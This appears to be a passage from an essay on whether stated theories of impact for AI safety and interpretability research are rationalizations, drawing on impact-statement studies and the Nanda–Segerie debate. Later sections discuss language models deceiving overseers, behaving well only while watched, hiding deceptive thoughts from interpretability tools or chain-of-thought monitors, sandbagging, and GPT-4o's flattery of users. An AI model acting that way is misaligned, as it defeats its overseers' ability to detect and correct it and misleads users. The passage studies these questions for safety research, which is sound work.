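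Marks did the opposite with his own method, SHIFT. He and his colleagues had a set of professional biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and they wanted a classifier that recognised profession and ignored gender. They used SHIFT to find the parts of the model that responded to gender and switch them off. They then compared SHIFT with the only reasonable baseline they could think of.

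Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier was much simpler than SHIFT and competitive with it. Even if deletion wouldn't work on similar tasks, he writes, SHIFT might not either. He therefore lowered his claim. He now worries that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion", and says he will keep worrying until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

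Sometimes a statement stays the same because the results really were neutral. The builders might find that their detector runs twice as fast as expected, which has no bearing on whether the release team will trust it. Results that match the authors' expectations also give them no reason to rewrite anything. A reader therefore needs to know which step in the pathway each main result bears on, and what the authors expected to find. A statement left unchanged after a clear failure in a step it depends on is much harder to explain than one left unchanged after irrelevant results, though the authors may simply have pasted in old text.

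### A new pathway replaces each one that fails

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern in people who rejected his ideas about AI. They often told him that he didn't have a PhD. He suspected that this was not their real reason, and that if he got one, they would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He thinks the same thing happened to Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or a doctorate, and he spent six years producing both. Yudkowsky never heard that any of these critics changed their minds, but he sympathised with Drexler and did not survey the critics.

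People can also do this with reasons in favour of something. Suppose the detector's builders expect in March that the release team will use it. In May they learn that a baseline catches the same lies, and they say the detector is really for future models. In July it fails on a larger model, and they say the project is a good way to train young researchers. They run the same experiments throughout. The participant who thought researchers were protecting the belief "my research is high value" had noticed this kind of substitution.

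A project can also have several real pathways to impact, though its authors may mention only one at a time. Losing a pathway should still make them value the project less. With three independent pathways, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. It falls to 19% when one fails and to 10% when a second does. If pathways keep failing, another project should eventually look better. A reader can ask whether the authors had listed the new pathway before the old one failed, and what they changed when they switched.

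Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Fake Justification* suggests a further check: accept a late justification only if it involves a new search that could really change the decision. In his example, a friend buys a gem-covered laptop for $1 million and defends the purchase by saying that it creates jobs, which will eventually help other people afford laptops. Someone who had set out to help people get laptops would have bought 5,000 cheap ones and given them away. If the detector's purpose is now to train young researchers, the check is whether someone looking for the best way to train them would have come up with this project.

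Researchers can pass this check even if they started with a tool. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), Marks takes the existing interpretability methods and asks which problems they suit. He calls this "a bit of an odd exercise", since people normally pick the problem first. He rules out much of his colleagues' work, concluding that if researchers can easily trigger and observe a behaviour, ordinary training will probably fix it better than interpretability can. That counts against most work on making models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safeguards. He sees more promise in problems that are hard to observe from outside, such as telling whether a model is failing a task on purpose.

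Even in a clear case of substitution, the cause can be uncertain. Yudkowsky lists self-deception among the reasons people can't easily explain their real disagreements, but he also lists intuitions that are hard to put into words and patterns learned from experience. He recommends asking people whether the reason they gave is the real one, and warns that psychoanalysing them in public tends to ruin the conversation.

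### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on two scales that help with some of these signs. Concreteness is how precisely the authors describe an action that someone could take. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action is useful outside interpretability. Both are matters of degree. Here is how some invented statements about the detector would score:

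| Statement | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "Our findings could inform safety research." | Low | Low |
| "The release team could block any model that gets high scores on more than 1% of its answers." | High | Low |
| "The release team tried this rule on six earlier models. It blocked two that the usual tests had passed, and investigators then confirmed that both had lied to users." | High | High |

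It is hard to see how work could combine low concreteness with high validation, since nobody can test an action that nobody has specified.

A low score on both scales doesn't mean the work is bad or that its authors are rationalizing. Orgad and colleagues put a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues in this group. The paper proposed that certain layers of a language model act like a memory, in which particular inputs retrieve particular stored content. It recommended no specific action but pointed later researchers towards methods for editing facts inside a model, which score highly on both scales. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative, and want the field to track usefulness without demanding it of every project at once.

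They also give researchers a checklist:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help solve.
2. Identify the audience.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and show its effects.
5. Test the method in realistic settings, including on large models.
6. Judge success by practical measures: whether the method beats standard baselines such as prompting, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives its audience explanations they can use.

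The team's companion guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), shows how to apply the first item. Researchers could ask why a model makes things up when asked medical questions, and whether the answer can help reduce the errors, instead of announcing that they will "analyze attention patterns".

Completing the checklist would expose a missing decision-maker or a pathway that stops at "understanding". The checklist also calls for comparisons with baselines, which could produce results that count against the work. But it has no item on what would make the researchers stop, or on whether their reasons have changed since they began, so a team can complete all six items for a project it would continue regardless.

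### How much each sign should count

Evaluators of social programmes have a method for weighing this kind of evidence. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* summarises a 2017 article by Befani and Stedman-Bryce, who demonstrated the method on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates two probabilities, which Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating* defines as sensitivity (the probability of finding the evidence if a hypothesis is true) and Type I error (the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false). Itad's evaluators choose both before they collect any evidence, to reduce the effect of their own confirmation bias.

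Suppose a reader wants to know whether a statement is a rationalization. All the frequencies in this example are invented. Of 200 statements, 100 are rationalizations and 100 are sincere, so the odds are even to begin with. Eighty of the rationalizations stop at "understanding", but so do 50 of the sincere statements. If a statement stops there, the probability that it is a rationalization is:

80 ÷ (80 + 50) ≈ 62%

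The reader has learned only a little. Now suppose that 70 of the rationalizations, but only 15 of the sincere statements, stayed the same after a result that undermined them. The same calculation gives 70 ÷ (70 + 15), or about 82%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio. A sign that is very common among rationalizations can still be weak evidence if it is also common among sincere statements.

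| Sign | Share of rationalizations | Share of sincere statements | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at "understanding" | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Unchanged after a damaging result | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 82% |
| Both, if independent | 56% | 7.5% | 7.5 | 88% |

The last row multiplies the frequencies, which is correct only if the signs are independent within each group, and these aren't. An author who promises only "understanding" can leave the sentence unchanged after almost any result, because it will still sound true. In the extreme case, every statement that stayed the same would also stop at "understanding". Both signs would then appear together in 70% of the rationalizations and 15% of the sincere statements, so adding the weaker sign would leave the probability at 82%.

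One vague sentence can show three signs at once: it names no decision-maker, stops at "understanding", and is compatible with every result. A reader who counts these as separate evidence will be far too confident that the theory is a rationalization. Evaluators have the same difficulty, and *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* proposes ways to decide what counts as a single independent observation.

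The probability that a statement is a rationalization also depends on how common rationalizations are. If only one statement in five were a rationalization, a statement that stops at "understanding" would have a 29% chance of being one, up from 20%, and a statement that stayed the same after a damaging result would have a 54% chance. So a reader who thinks most researchers are sincere should need more than one vague sentence to change their mind about a particular project.

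### Rewriting a vague statement

Here is an invented statement of a familiar kind. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models.

> This project improves our understanding of transformers, which could inform safety.

It doesn't identify a decision-maker, and it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict it. To make it more specific, the authors have to decide what they are actually going to do. One possible version is:

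> The release team at Company A decides which new models need a two-week manual audit before launch. To help them decide, we will build a classifier that detects lies from a model's internal activity. By 30 June 2027 we will compare it with a second model, prompted as well as we can to label each answer as honest or dishonest. Both methods will get the same labelled examples, and we will set each to wrongly flag one honest answer in a thousand. We will test them on a model that we did not use to build the classifier. If the classifier does not catch at least 10 more of every hundred lies than the prompted model does, we will stop developing it and publish the comparison.

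The researchers now have a user, the release team, and a decision for that team to make. A reader can check both by contacting Company A. The comparison is what Marks calls a fair fight, in which the baseline gets the same information as the new method. Marks thought that asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been very hard to beat in all the work he knew of on classifying statements as true or false. He advises looking for cases where prompting fails.

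The date keeps the authors from calling the project early-stage forever, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends time limits even for exploratory work. The last sentence is the stop condition. On Orgad and colleagues' scales, the new statement is high on concreteness but still low on validation, because its authors haven't tested anything yet.

The rewrite can't show why the authors chose the project. They may have picked it because they already had the software, then written this paragraph in an afternoon or had a language model write it in seconds. A precise statement can be as insincere as a vague one. The authors could also set the target at a level they had already reached in unpublished tests. If they miss it, they could rename the classifier and continue.

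Readers can check some of this after 30 June. If the classifier misses the target and the researchers stop, the stop condition was real, even if the project began for some other reason. If the classifier meets the target, readers still won't know whether the researchers would have stopped.

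## What have studies of impact statements found?

The vague sentence about transformers was made up, but researchers write real statements like it when a form requires one. Social scientists have interviewed some of these researchers, and other teams have coded and counted their statements. Most of this work concerns ordinary science or machine learning, so it applies only indirectly to AI safety.

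### Grant applications

For more than a decade, British research councils asked grant applicants for a "pathways to impact" statement explaining how their findings would reach people who could use them. Australian funders asked for similar statements. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) analysed what 50 academics in the two countries said about writing them.

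Many of them admitted to embellishing. *Impact sensationalism*, Chubb and Watermeyer's own summary of the study, quotes one British professor as saying, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another said they wouldn't believe such claims themselves, but that the claims would help them get the money. An Australian professor thought anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their university. Others saw nothing dishonest in it. An Australian lecturer said applicants were telling a good story about how the work might fit into a bigger picture, which took some imagination but wasn't lying.

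The first professor seems to have wanted to do basic science and then supplied an impact because the form asked for one, which is close to a post hoc theory of impact. Yet the councils did not strictly require applicants to claim an impact. Their guidance let applicants use the statement to explain why no pathway to impact was possible, though it expected few to need this. The academics also disagreed about whether impact affected funding decisions, even when they had assessed grants themselves. Applicants who aren't sure whether reviewers care about impact have a reason to write something impressive.

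Fifty interviews can show that embellishment happens and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, responded that a small number of proposals went too far, but that most were accurate and expert reviewers could tell the difference. Chubb and Watermeyer complained that journalists had sensationalised the study's findings. To find out how common embellishment is, somebody would have to compare a large sample of statements with what the applicants knew when they wrote them.

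In *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?* (2020), Watermeyer reported that academics had told him they filled in the impact section of funding applications automatically or left it to impact specialists to ghostwrite. A ghostwriter who joins after the project is designed can report why the academic chose it only if the academic explains. Other people complained to him that funders rarely followed up on the claims, and that researchers often spent money meant for impact on something else. He was summarising conversations in an opinion article and gave no figures.

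Reviewers' preferences may also affect what applicants write. Lai Ma and three colleagues studied reviewers' comments on the impact statements in a 2016 programme run by Science Foundation Ireland. The funder defined impact broadly, from links with industry to quality of life, but reviewers seemed to favour short-term, tangible impacts. They also wrote more concretely about applicants' planned activities than about eventual outcomes. Some explained that they couldn't assess long-term impact because it depended on what the research found. Ma and her colleagues concluded that funders of exploratory research should judge the planned activities and stop asking for predictions. The study covers one programme and did not analyse the impact statements, so it can't show whether applicants adapted to reviewers' preferences. If they did, they may have described the pathway to impact that was easiest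 to review rather than the one they cared about most.

Asking for harms as well as benefits does not guarantee a more thoughtful answer. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a British research council required nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their work, including risks to society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who engaged more fully had brought in specialists from other disciplines. A thin statement can therefore come from inexperience rather than a wish to mislead.

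UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder that oversees the councils, dropped the separate statement on 1 March 2020. EPSRC (2020), its council for engineering and physical sciences, gave reviewers the official reasons. UKRI wanted to cut bureaucracy, and it thought the statement had already changed the research culture as intended. It also wanted applicants to plan for impact throughout a proposal, in ways that suited their discipline, instead of filling in a "one size fits all" section. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* reports that UKRI also said the statements had been of little benefit in making funding decisions. UKRI did not give embellishment as a reason for dropping them.

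After the change, applicants still had to think about impact, because EPSRC told reviewers to consider it when judging a proposal's quality, including whether the approach was a suitable way of achieving impact. But EPSRC stopped its practice of returning a pathways statement before funding the proposal if a panel had marked it "unsatisfactory". Under that practice, some applicants must have revised their pathway after a panel had already assessed the project.

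### Machine learning papers

Influential machine learning papers seldom gave a social purpose before conferences asked for one. Abeba Birhane and colleagues coded 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), explains that they analysed more than 3,500 sentences and examined each paper's "justificatory chain", the reasoning used to justify its contribution. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project connected to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harms.

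Two people separately coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement about which values a paper promoted had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of work, but people could still dispute how individual papers were coded. The sample contains only highly cited papers, which may differ from ordinary ones. An author who never mentions a societal need may still have had one in mind, since nobody required them to write it down.

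In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers submit to a conference when the research is finished, whereas funders ask about impact before the research starts. The NeurIPS requirement therefore meant that all the statements came after the research was done. This timing isn't a sign of rationalization, because the organisers had asked what might follow from the work, not why the authors had chosen it.

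Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of authors opted out, for example by writing only "Not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The differences between subjects were large:

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
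|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

The longest statement, 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing its ethical issues.

When NeurIPS asked, 90% of authors wrote something about broader impact, including three quarters of the theorists, while only 15% of the earlier papers had explained a connection to society unprompted. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Birhane and colleagues looked for a connection between the project and a need, whereas Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read only the shorter ones to decide. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many authors wrote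 statements because they were asked to. Some may still have been glad of the chance to write down what they already thought.

Authors wrote about benefits more than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative" per statement. For "strength" and "limitation", the counts were 1.3 and 0.6. They call this a crude proxy, because an author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare has probably claimed a benefit without using any of the listed words.

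Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely and coded how authors described consequences, including how specific and certain they were. Ashurst and colleagues report that some authors in the sample left out harms, said there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Some discussed effects on their technical field but not on society. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness in 21%, privacy in 19%, and effects on jobs in 6%. Authors also disagreed about how far ahead to look. Ashurst and colleagues found some who considered only immediate effects, for instance within six months. By that standard, most research meant to make future AI systems safer would have no broader impact to report.

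*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey with 50 responses, 74% of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of these submitters had spent less than two hours on their statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. One respondent commented, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made them reflect on their work.

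The sample is tiny for a conference with more than 9,000 submissions, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The two-hour figure is also ambiguous, because a researcher who has thought about a project's purpose for years could write it down in twenty minutes.

Over 75% of the submitters believed the statements had not counted at all in the decision on their paper, which may be the more useful finding. NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers solely because of them. NeurIPS authors who thought nothing was at stake had a reason to be brief, while grant applicants had a reason to exaggerate if they thought money was at stake. Somebody coding both kinds of text could find them equally vague, so vagueness alone is weak evidence of which pressure produced it.

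NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) makes the checklist mandatory and still expects authors to consider negative effects on society. They can discuss these anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counts towards the page limit, unlike in 2020. One checklist question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts.

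*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" to the checklist question on impacts. It explains that the paper discusses benefits, such as a more efficient way to diagnose how training is going, but not harms or misuse, because the method is "itself a tool for furthering understanding of neural networks". The answer is candid about what the paper omits, but it also uses "understanding" as a reason not to consider later consequences, much as some theories of impact do. One checklist can't show how common this reasoning is.

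### Interpretability papers

Interpretability researchers have also tried to measure whether anyone uses their work. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied its influence on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text. They built a network of 185,384 papers from those published at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and coded the themes of 556 papers from their titles and abstracts.

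Their category, "interpretability and analysis", includes any work that aims to understand more deeply how NLP systems behave or work inside. This is much broader than mechanistic interpretability. For example, a dataset for testing whether models repeat stereotypes can count, even if nobody looks inside a model.

By most of the measures Mosbach and colleagues used, interpretability research has been influential. Most of its citations came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper 57% of the time. Among survey respondents who worked in other areas, 60% said interpretability research had given them research ideas and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can do. Mosbach and colleagues then looked at papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on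 one of its ten most-cited papers. More than a third of these proposed new methods, such as ways of reducing bias in models.

The most-cited papers in the rest of the field depended less on interpretability research. Of the top 50 papers outside interpretability, 22 drew heavily on some interpretability work and 28 on none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that highly influential work cites interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That is a reasonable summary of the 28, but the other 22 are a sizeable minority. Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, also determined which papers "drew heavily" on others, without reports from the citing authors.

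Survey respondents similarly mostly agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or, as Mosbach and colleagues suggest, outsiders may read only its best papers. The difference suggests that researchers don't always exaggerate the importance of their own field.

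A few respondents rejected the idea that interpretability needs to be useful to the rest of NLP. One wrote: "It's cool! That's enough for me." This respondent stated a motive openly instead of rationalizing it with a theory of impact. Another objected that the survey covered whether interpretability was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. That is a serious gap for anyone using the results to defend a choice of project.

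The study has other limits that matter for AI safety. It leaves out the big machine learning conferences, blog posts by AI companies, and the online forums where researchers publish much of the work on mechanistic interpretability. PhD students supplied 41% of the survey responses, and only one response came from an industry practitioner who was not a researcher. The study also excluded influence on policy. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025) suggests that different topics influence policy. Language modelling drew most of the academic and public attention to NLP, but ethics, bias and fairness drew more attention in policy discussions.

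Orgad and colleagues, who rate work by its concreteness and validation, report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who explicitly said the work was not actionable enough. They partly blame publication standards. Interpretability researchers can publish a paper because its method is new, without showing a use for it, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering".

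A paper counted toward the 21.8% if even one reviewer made this criticism and the others disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure the share of interpretability research that has no use. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would need to object to only about 8% of papers for the total to reach 22%. The workshop's theme probably attracted authors who already cared about practical use, which would make the share lower than in the field as a whole, but it also prompted reviewers to look for the problem, which would make it higher. A paper that wasn't criticized for this wasn't necessarily actionable, since a reviewer may have had more urgent complaints.

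### AI safety papers

Nobody seems to have coded the stated theories of impact in AI safety papers the way Birhane and colleagues coded justifications in machine learning. The nearest study is *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic, method and evidence. Interpretability was the largest topic, at 35%. Almost 94% of all the papers relied on automated metrics, but only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, 0.4% audited a system and about 1% studied people.

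These numbers are relevant to the later steps of a pathway. If the builders of the deception detector write that a release team could use it, the best evidence would come from a real team using it on a real model. Very few papers contain such evidence, though somebody else may test that last step later. The sample also comes almost entirely from machine learning and NLP conferences. It contains only 28 papers on AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks combined, so it provides little evidence about the work that AI companies and government institutes do on those subjects.

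### What came first

Two researchers could write the same sentence on the same form, even if one chose the project for that reason and the other thought of the reason the night before the deadline. Anyone coding the sentence for vagueness would give both the same score. If their projects produced the same paper, it would also receive the same citations, and reviewers would find it equally actionable.

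None of these studies recorded what researchers thought before they chose a project, so they can't show how often the reason came afterwards. Interviews like Chubb and Watermeyer's mainly identify researchers who know they embellished and are willing to admit it. Asking each researcher how the project began might work better, but it would still miss any who are as unaware of their real reasons as the people in the choice-blindness experiments. The ghostwritten statements and the ones that EPSRC sent back show only that somebody wrote the text late, and the applicant may have had the same reason in mind from the start.

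## Did the reasons listed for interpretability survive criticism?

Readers can trace what happens to a published reason after someone criticizes it, even if they don't know why the researcher chose the project. Interpretability has an unusually good public record of this. In 2022 Nanda published his list of 19 reasons for doing interpretability research, and the next year a critic answered them almost one by one.

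The complaint that the field had methods before it had purposes is older. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, wrote that it had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". At the time, interpretability mostly meant explaining a model's predictions to the people who had to use them. Researchers often justified it by saying that a doctor would never accept a network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton objected that few of them had asked doctors what they wanted explained, and that papers called a model interpretable because it was simple or produced an appealing picture, without saying what the interpretation was for.

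Lipton partly blamed conferences, which published new algorithms but rarely published papers asking what the algorithms should achieve. He based this on his impression of the field and did not count papers. He also thought the demand for explanations was reasonable. When some critics said that people can't explain their own decisions either, he replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that such explanations deserve less confidence.

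### Where the 19 reasons came from

Nanda was already an interpretability researcher at Anthropic when he wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, and he was open about that. He kept hearing different arguments for how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, and he spent one to three hours writing them down to think more clearly about a question that mattered to his job. Several came from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger reported the opinions of Olah, one of the founders of interpretability.

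Many of the items overlap, as Nanda warned. They fall into six rough groups:

| Group | Example | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Checking models | Look for deception before release | The developer |
| Changing training | Reward a model for having the right reasons | The developer |
| Helping other safety research | Find out why a model gave a harmful answer | Alignment researchers |
| Forecasting | Predict sudden jumps in ability | Researchers and planners |
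| Changing expectations | Let regulators require audits | Governments, rival companies, other AI researchers |
| Replacing AI systems | Read out what a model has learned and use it without deploying the model | Scientists and engineers |

A small discussion group rated the reasons out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research came first and auditing for deception second. The two lowest-rated reasons were helping regulators and helping rival developers trust each other, both of which depend on people outside the research team. Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff and asked readers not to take them seriously.

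In one item, Nanda asked whether interpretability needs a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding these systems would not help. This is the purest example of a pathway that stops at "understanding". He labelled it "epistemic learned helplessness", so he was probably not offering it as his best argument. In a later review, he wrote that his main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, basically stood. He still went back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact every day or just do good science and take whatever useful results came easily.

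The list inspired the 2023 workshop session on model internals. According to *Impact stories for model internals*, the organiser prepared 11 possible stories. Participants picked the ones that excited them most and discussed what success would look like and how each might fail. For each story, the organiser suggested asking how much people would need to understand, how much of the model they would need to explain, and whether another method could do the same job without looking inside the model.

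The answers vary a lot between theories of impact. You can use a crude method to find an example of a model misbehaving, because one good example is enough, but you have to be extremely thorough to show that a model has no dangerous abilities.

Three people who gave feedback beforehand each favoured a different reason: scientific understanding, editing models, and auditing. The organiser had expected more scepticism about getting models to reveal what they know, and was surprised by the interest in it. An exercise in which people start with excitement and then look for a reason could easily produce rationalizations. This one at least included questions that could have unwelcome answers, although the write-up doesn't mention anyone changing projects because of them.

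### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, had come to interpretability in a similar way. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he recalls that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and settled on interpretability "without asking too many questions". By August 2023 he thought he had steered too many students towards it. At the end of one training programme, ARENA, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability.

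Someone who had run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that interpretability suited this well. This person had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If such cases are common, the field's popularity draws fewer researchers away from other safety projects than Segerie feared.

Segerie's broadest objection was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. In his answers to Nanda's items, he wrote "Not the most direct way" six times. For example, Nanda had suggested that companies might come to see interpreting a model as part of due diligence before launch. Segerie thought ordinary evaluations were more direct, and pointed to a paper with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, none of which mentioned interpretability.

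Two years later, Potts (2025), a supporter of the field, conceded much of this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He lists cases in which interpretability improved models, but says he still has no success story for safety. His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped.

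This is strong evidence about current models but weaker evidence about future ones, which might hide their faults better. The comparison also needs a fair account of the alternatives. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that some of Segerie's objections, such as the worry about making models more capable, applied to any technique for building aligned models. Ngo complained that Segerie had listed other research directions without arguing for them.

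Segerie also thought that researchers were trying to use interpretability for too many aims at once, and that pursuing each one separately is usually easier. The workshop's questions support this view. A team that wants striking examples of failure needs different tools from a team that wants proof of safety, so a project meant to provide both may not be designed for either.

He next complained that interpretability explained things only after people had found them by other means. His example was grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. Researchers saw this happen and then looked inside the network to find out how.

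Nanda's own example was induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a sequence it has seen before. They appear quite suddenly during training, and Nanda hoped such findings would help predict jumps in the abilities of future models. Segerie answered that researchers could already see the jump by measuring the model's errors and asking it to copy random sequences. He said looking inside the model showed only that the new ability arrived with the induction heads. He added that researchers had chosen induction heads because they were easy to study.

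An after-the-fact explanation can still be useful if it predicts something new, and scientists often begin with easy cases. But Nanda had offered prediction as the benefit, so his pathway depended on a successful prediction. Ngo rejected this way of judging research, arguing that nobody can describe the uses of a discovery before making it. This argument supports interpretability research in general, but not any particular reason on the list.

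### Auditing a model for deception

The imaginary detector would audit models for deception, which Segerie called the main motivation for interpretability. Olah compared auditing a model before release to a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot. Nanda thought finding deception would require much less than a full understanding of the model, perhaps only the ability to examine random parts of it.

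Segerie did not see how studying random parts of a model would help. In one well-known study, researchers worked out how GPT-2, a small early language model, chooses between "Mary" and "John" when completing a sentence. Their diagram was already complicated, yet it did not explain why the model predicted a name at all, and it would not help anyone detect a lie.

Segerie also used Hubinger's own work, which described eight levels of interpretability tools. By his reading, only levels seven and eight offered a way to fight deception, and the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also warned that there might be no deceptive thoughts to find. A model might behave well because it has learned that this is a good strategy while people are watching, and have no plan for what to do later, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for being in a jungle.

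Segerie preferred to watch what models write. He expected the first dangerous systems to need to reason in words, and thought people could monitor those words more easily than internal activity. Hubinger replied that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to use interpretability against deception, but had left out his view that the other methods were even harder. A model doesn't have to write its deception down legibly, and training it to stop writing deceptive things may just make it better at hiding them. Hubinger hoped interpretability would let developers select for the kinds of thinking they want.

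That hope has a similar weakness. If developers train a model against a tool that reads its thoughts, the model may learn to think in ways the tool can't read. Nanda raised this problem when he published his list, so he favoured using the tools to audit a finished model, which gets no feedback from them. Others in his discussion group thought that using the tools during training might prevent a model from becoming a skilled deceiver, because it would have to start as a clumsy one, which the tools would catch. The two sides disagreed about how training works, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

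Shah defended a less demanding use. After a model does something alarming, researchers could look inside it to find out whether it was deceiving people or had missed a relevant fact. They would be explaining one known event rather than searching the whole model for a danger that might not exist. He said he didn't try to reason too far backward from such uses to current projects, because he found it hard to predict what the tools would eventually do. But he wanted researchers to try practical tasks, since someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at them.

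Nanda, who wrote the original list, lowered his own expectations in May 2025. He argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research was unlikely to produce a highly reliable way of checking superintelligent systems, whether or not it involved looking inside them. Part of the difficulty is proving that deception is absent, because if researchers understand 99% of a model and find none, it may be in the remaining 1%.

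One reader suggested running only the part of a model that people understand. Another agreed in principle but said that existing explanations covered at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they addressed. Nanda added that many individually sensible parts might combine into something nobody expected. He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one of several imperfect defences.

Even a successful audit helps only if it changes what happens. In a footnote, Segerie repeated Shah's argument that it may not. If the audit finds that a model is safe, the company would have been fine without it, and if it finds that the model is dangerous, the company holds it back but a less careful rival may release a similar one. Segerie considered this a weaker objection, but it implies that the company's decision alone may not be enough. Audits would help more if the evidence also persuaded rivals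 or governments to slow down, which was another idea on Nanda's list. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one safety researcher doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive.

### Listing every feature

A more ambitious plan, which Nanda called enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie was most confident in his criticism of this plan. He mainly argued that features aren't dangerous by themselves. If a model has a feature that responds to pictures of guns, it might be planning violence, or it might just be good at recognising guns. He compared features to atoms, since you can learn little from atoms about whether the molecules they form are poisonous.

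This is a good reason not to treat the list as conclusive, but it matters less if the list is only used to decide where to look. One reader of Nanda's 2025 essay imagined a model writing a cake recipe while its internal activity was about complex bioengineering. Neither topic is alarming by itself, but the combination would be worth investigating.

Segerie's second argument was that there are too many combinations of neurons to search. Researchers thought that models store more features than they have neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons, which is called superposition. Checking neurons one at a time would therefore miss most features, and checking every combination is infeasible because even 50 neurons have more than a quadrillion subsets. But this argument rules out only brute-force search. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns which patterns to look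 for without trying them all.

He also argued that the most worrying properties belong to the whole system, which could deceive people even if none of its parts is deceptive. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of knowing the date, its location and what its users need. Each of these is useful, so removing them would make the model worse at its job.

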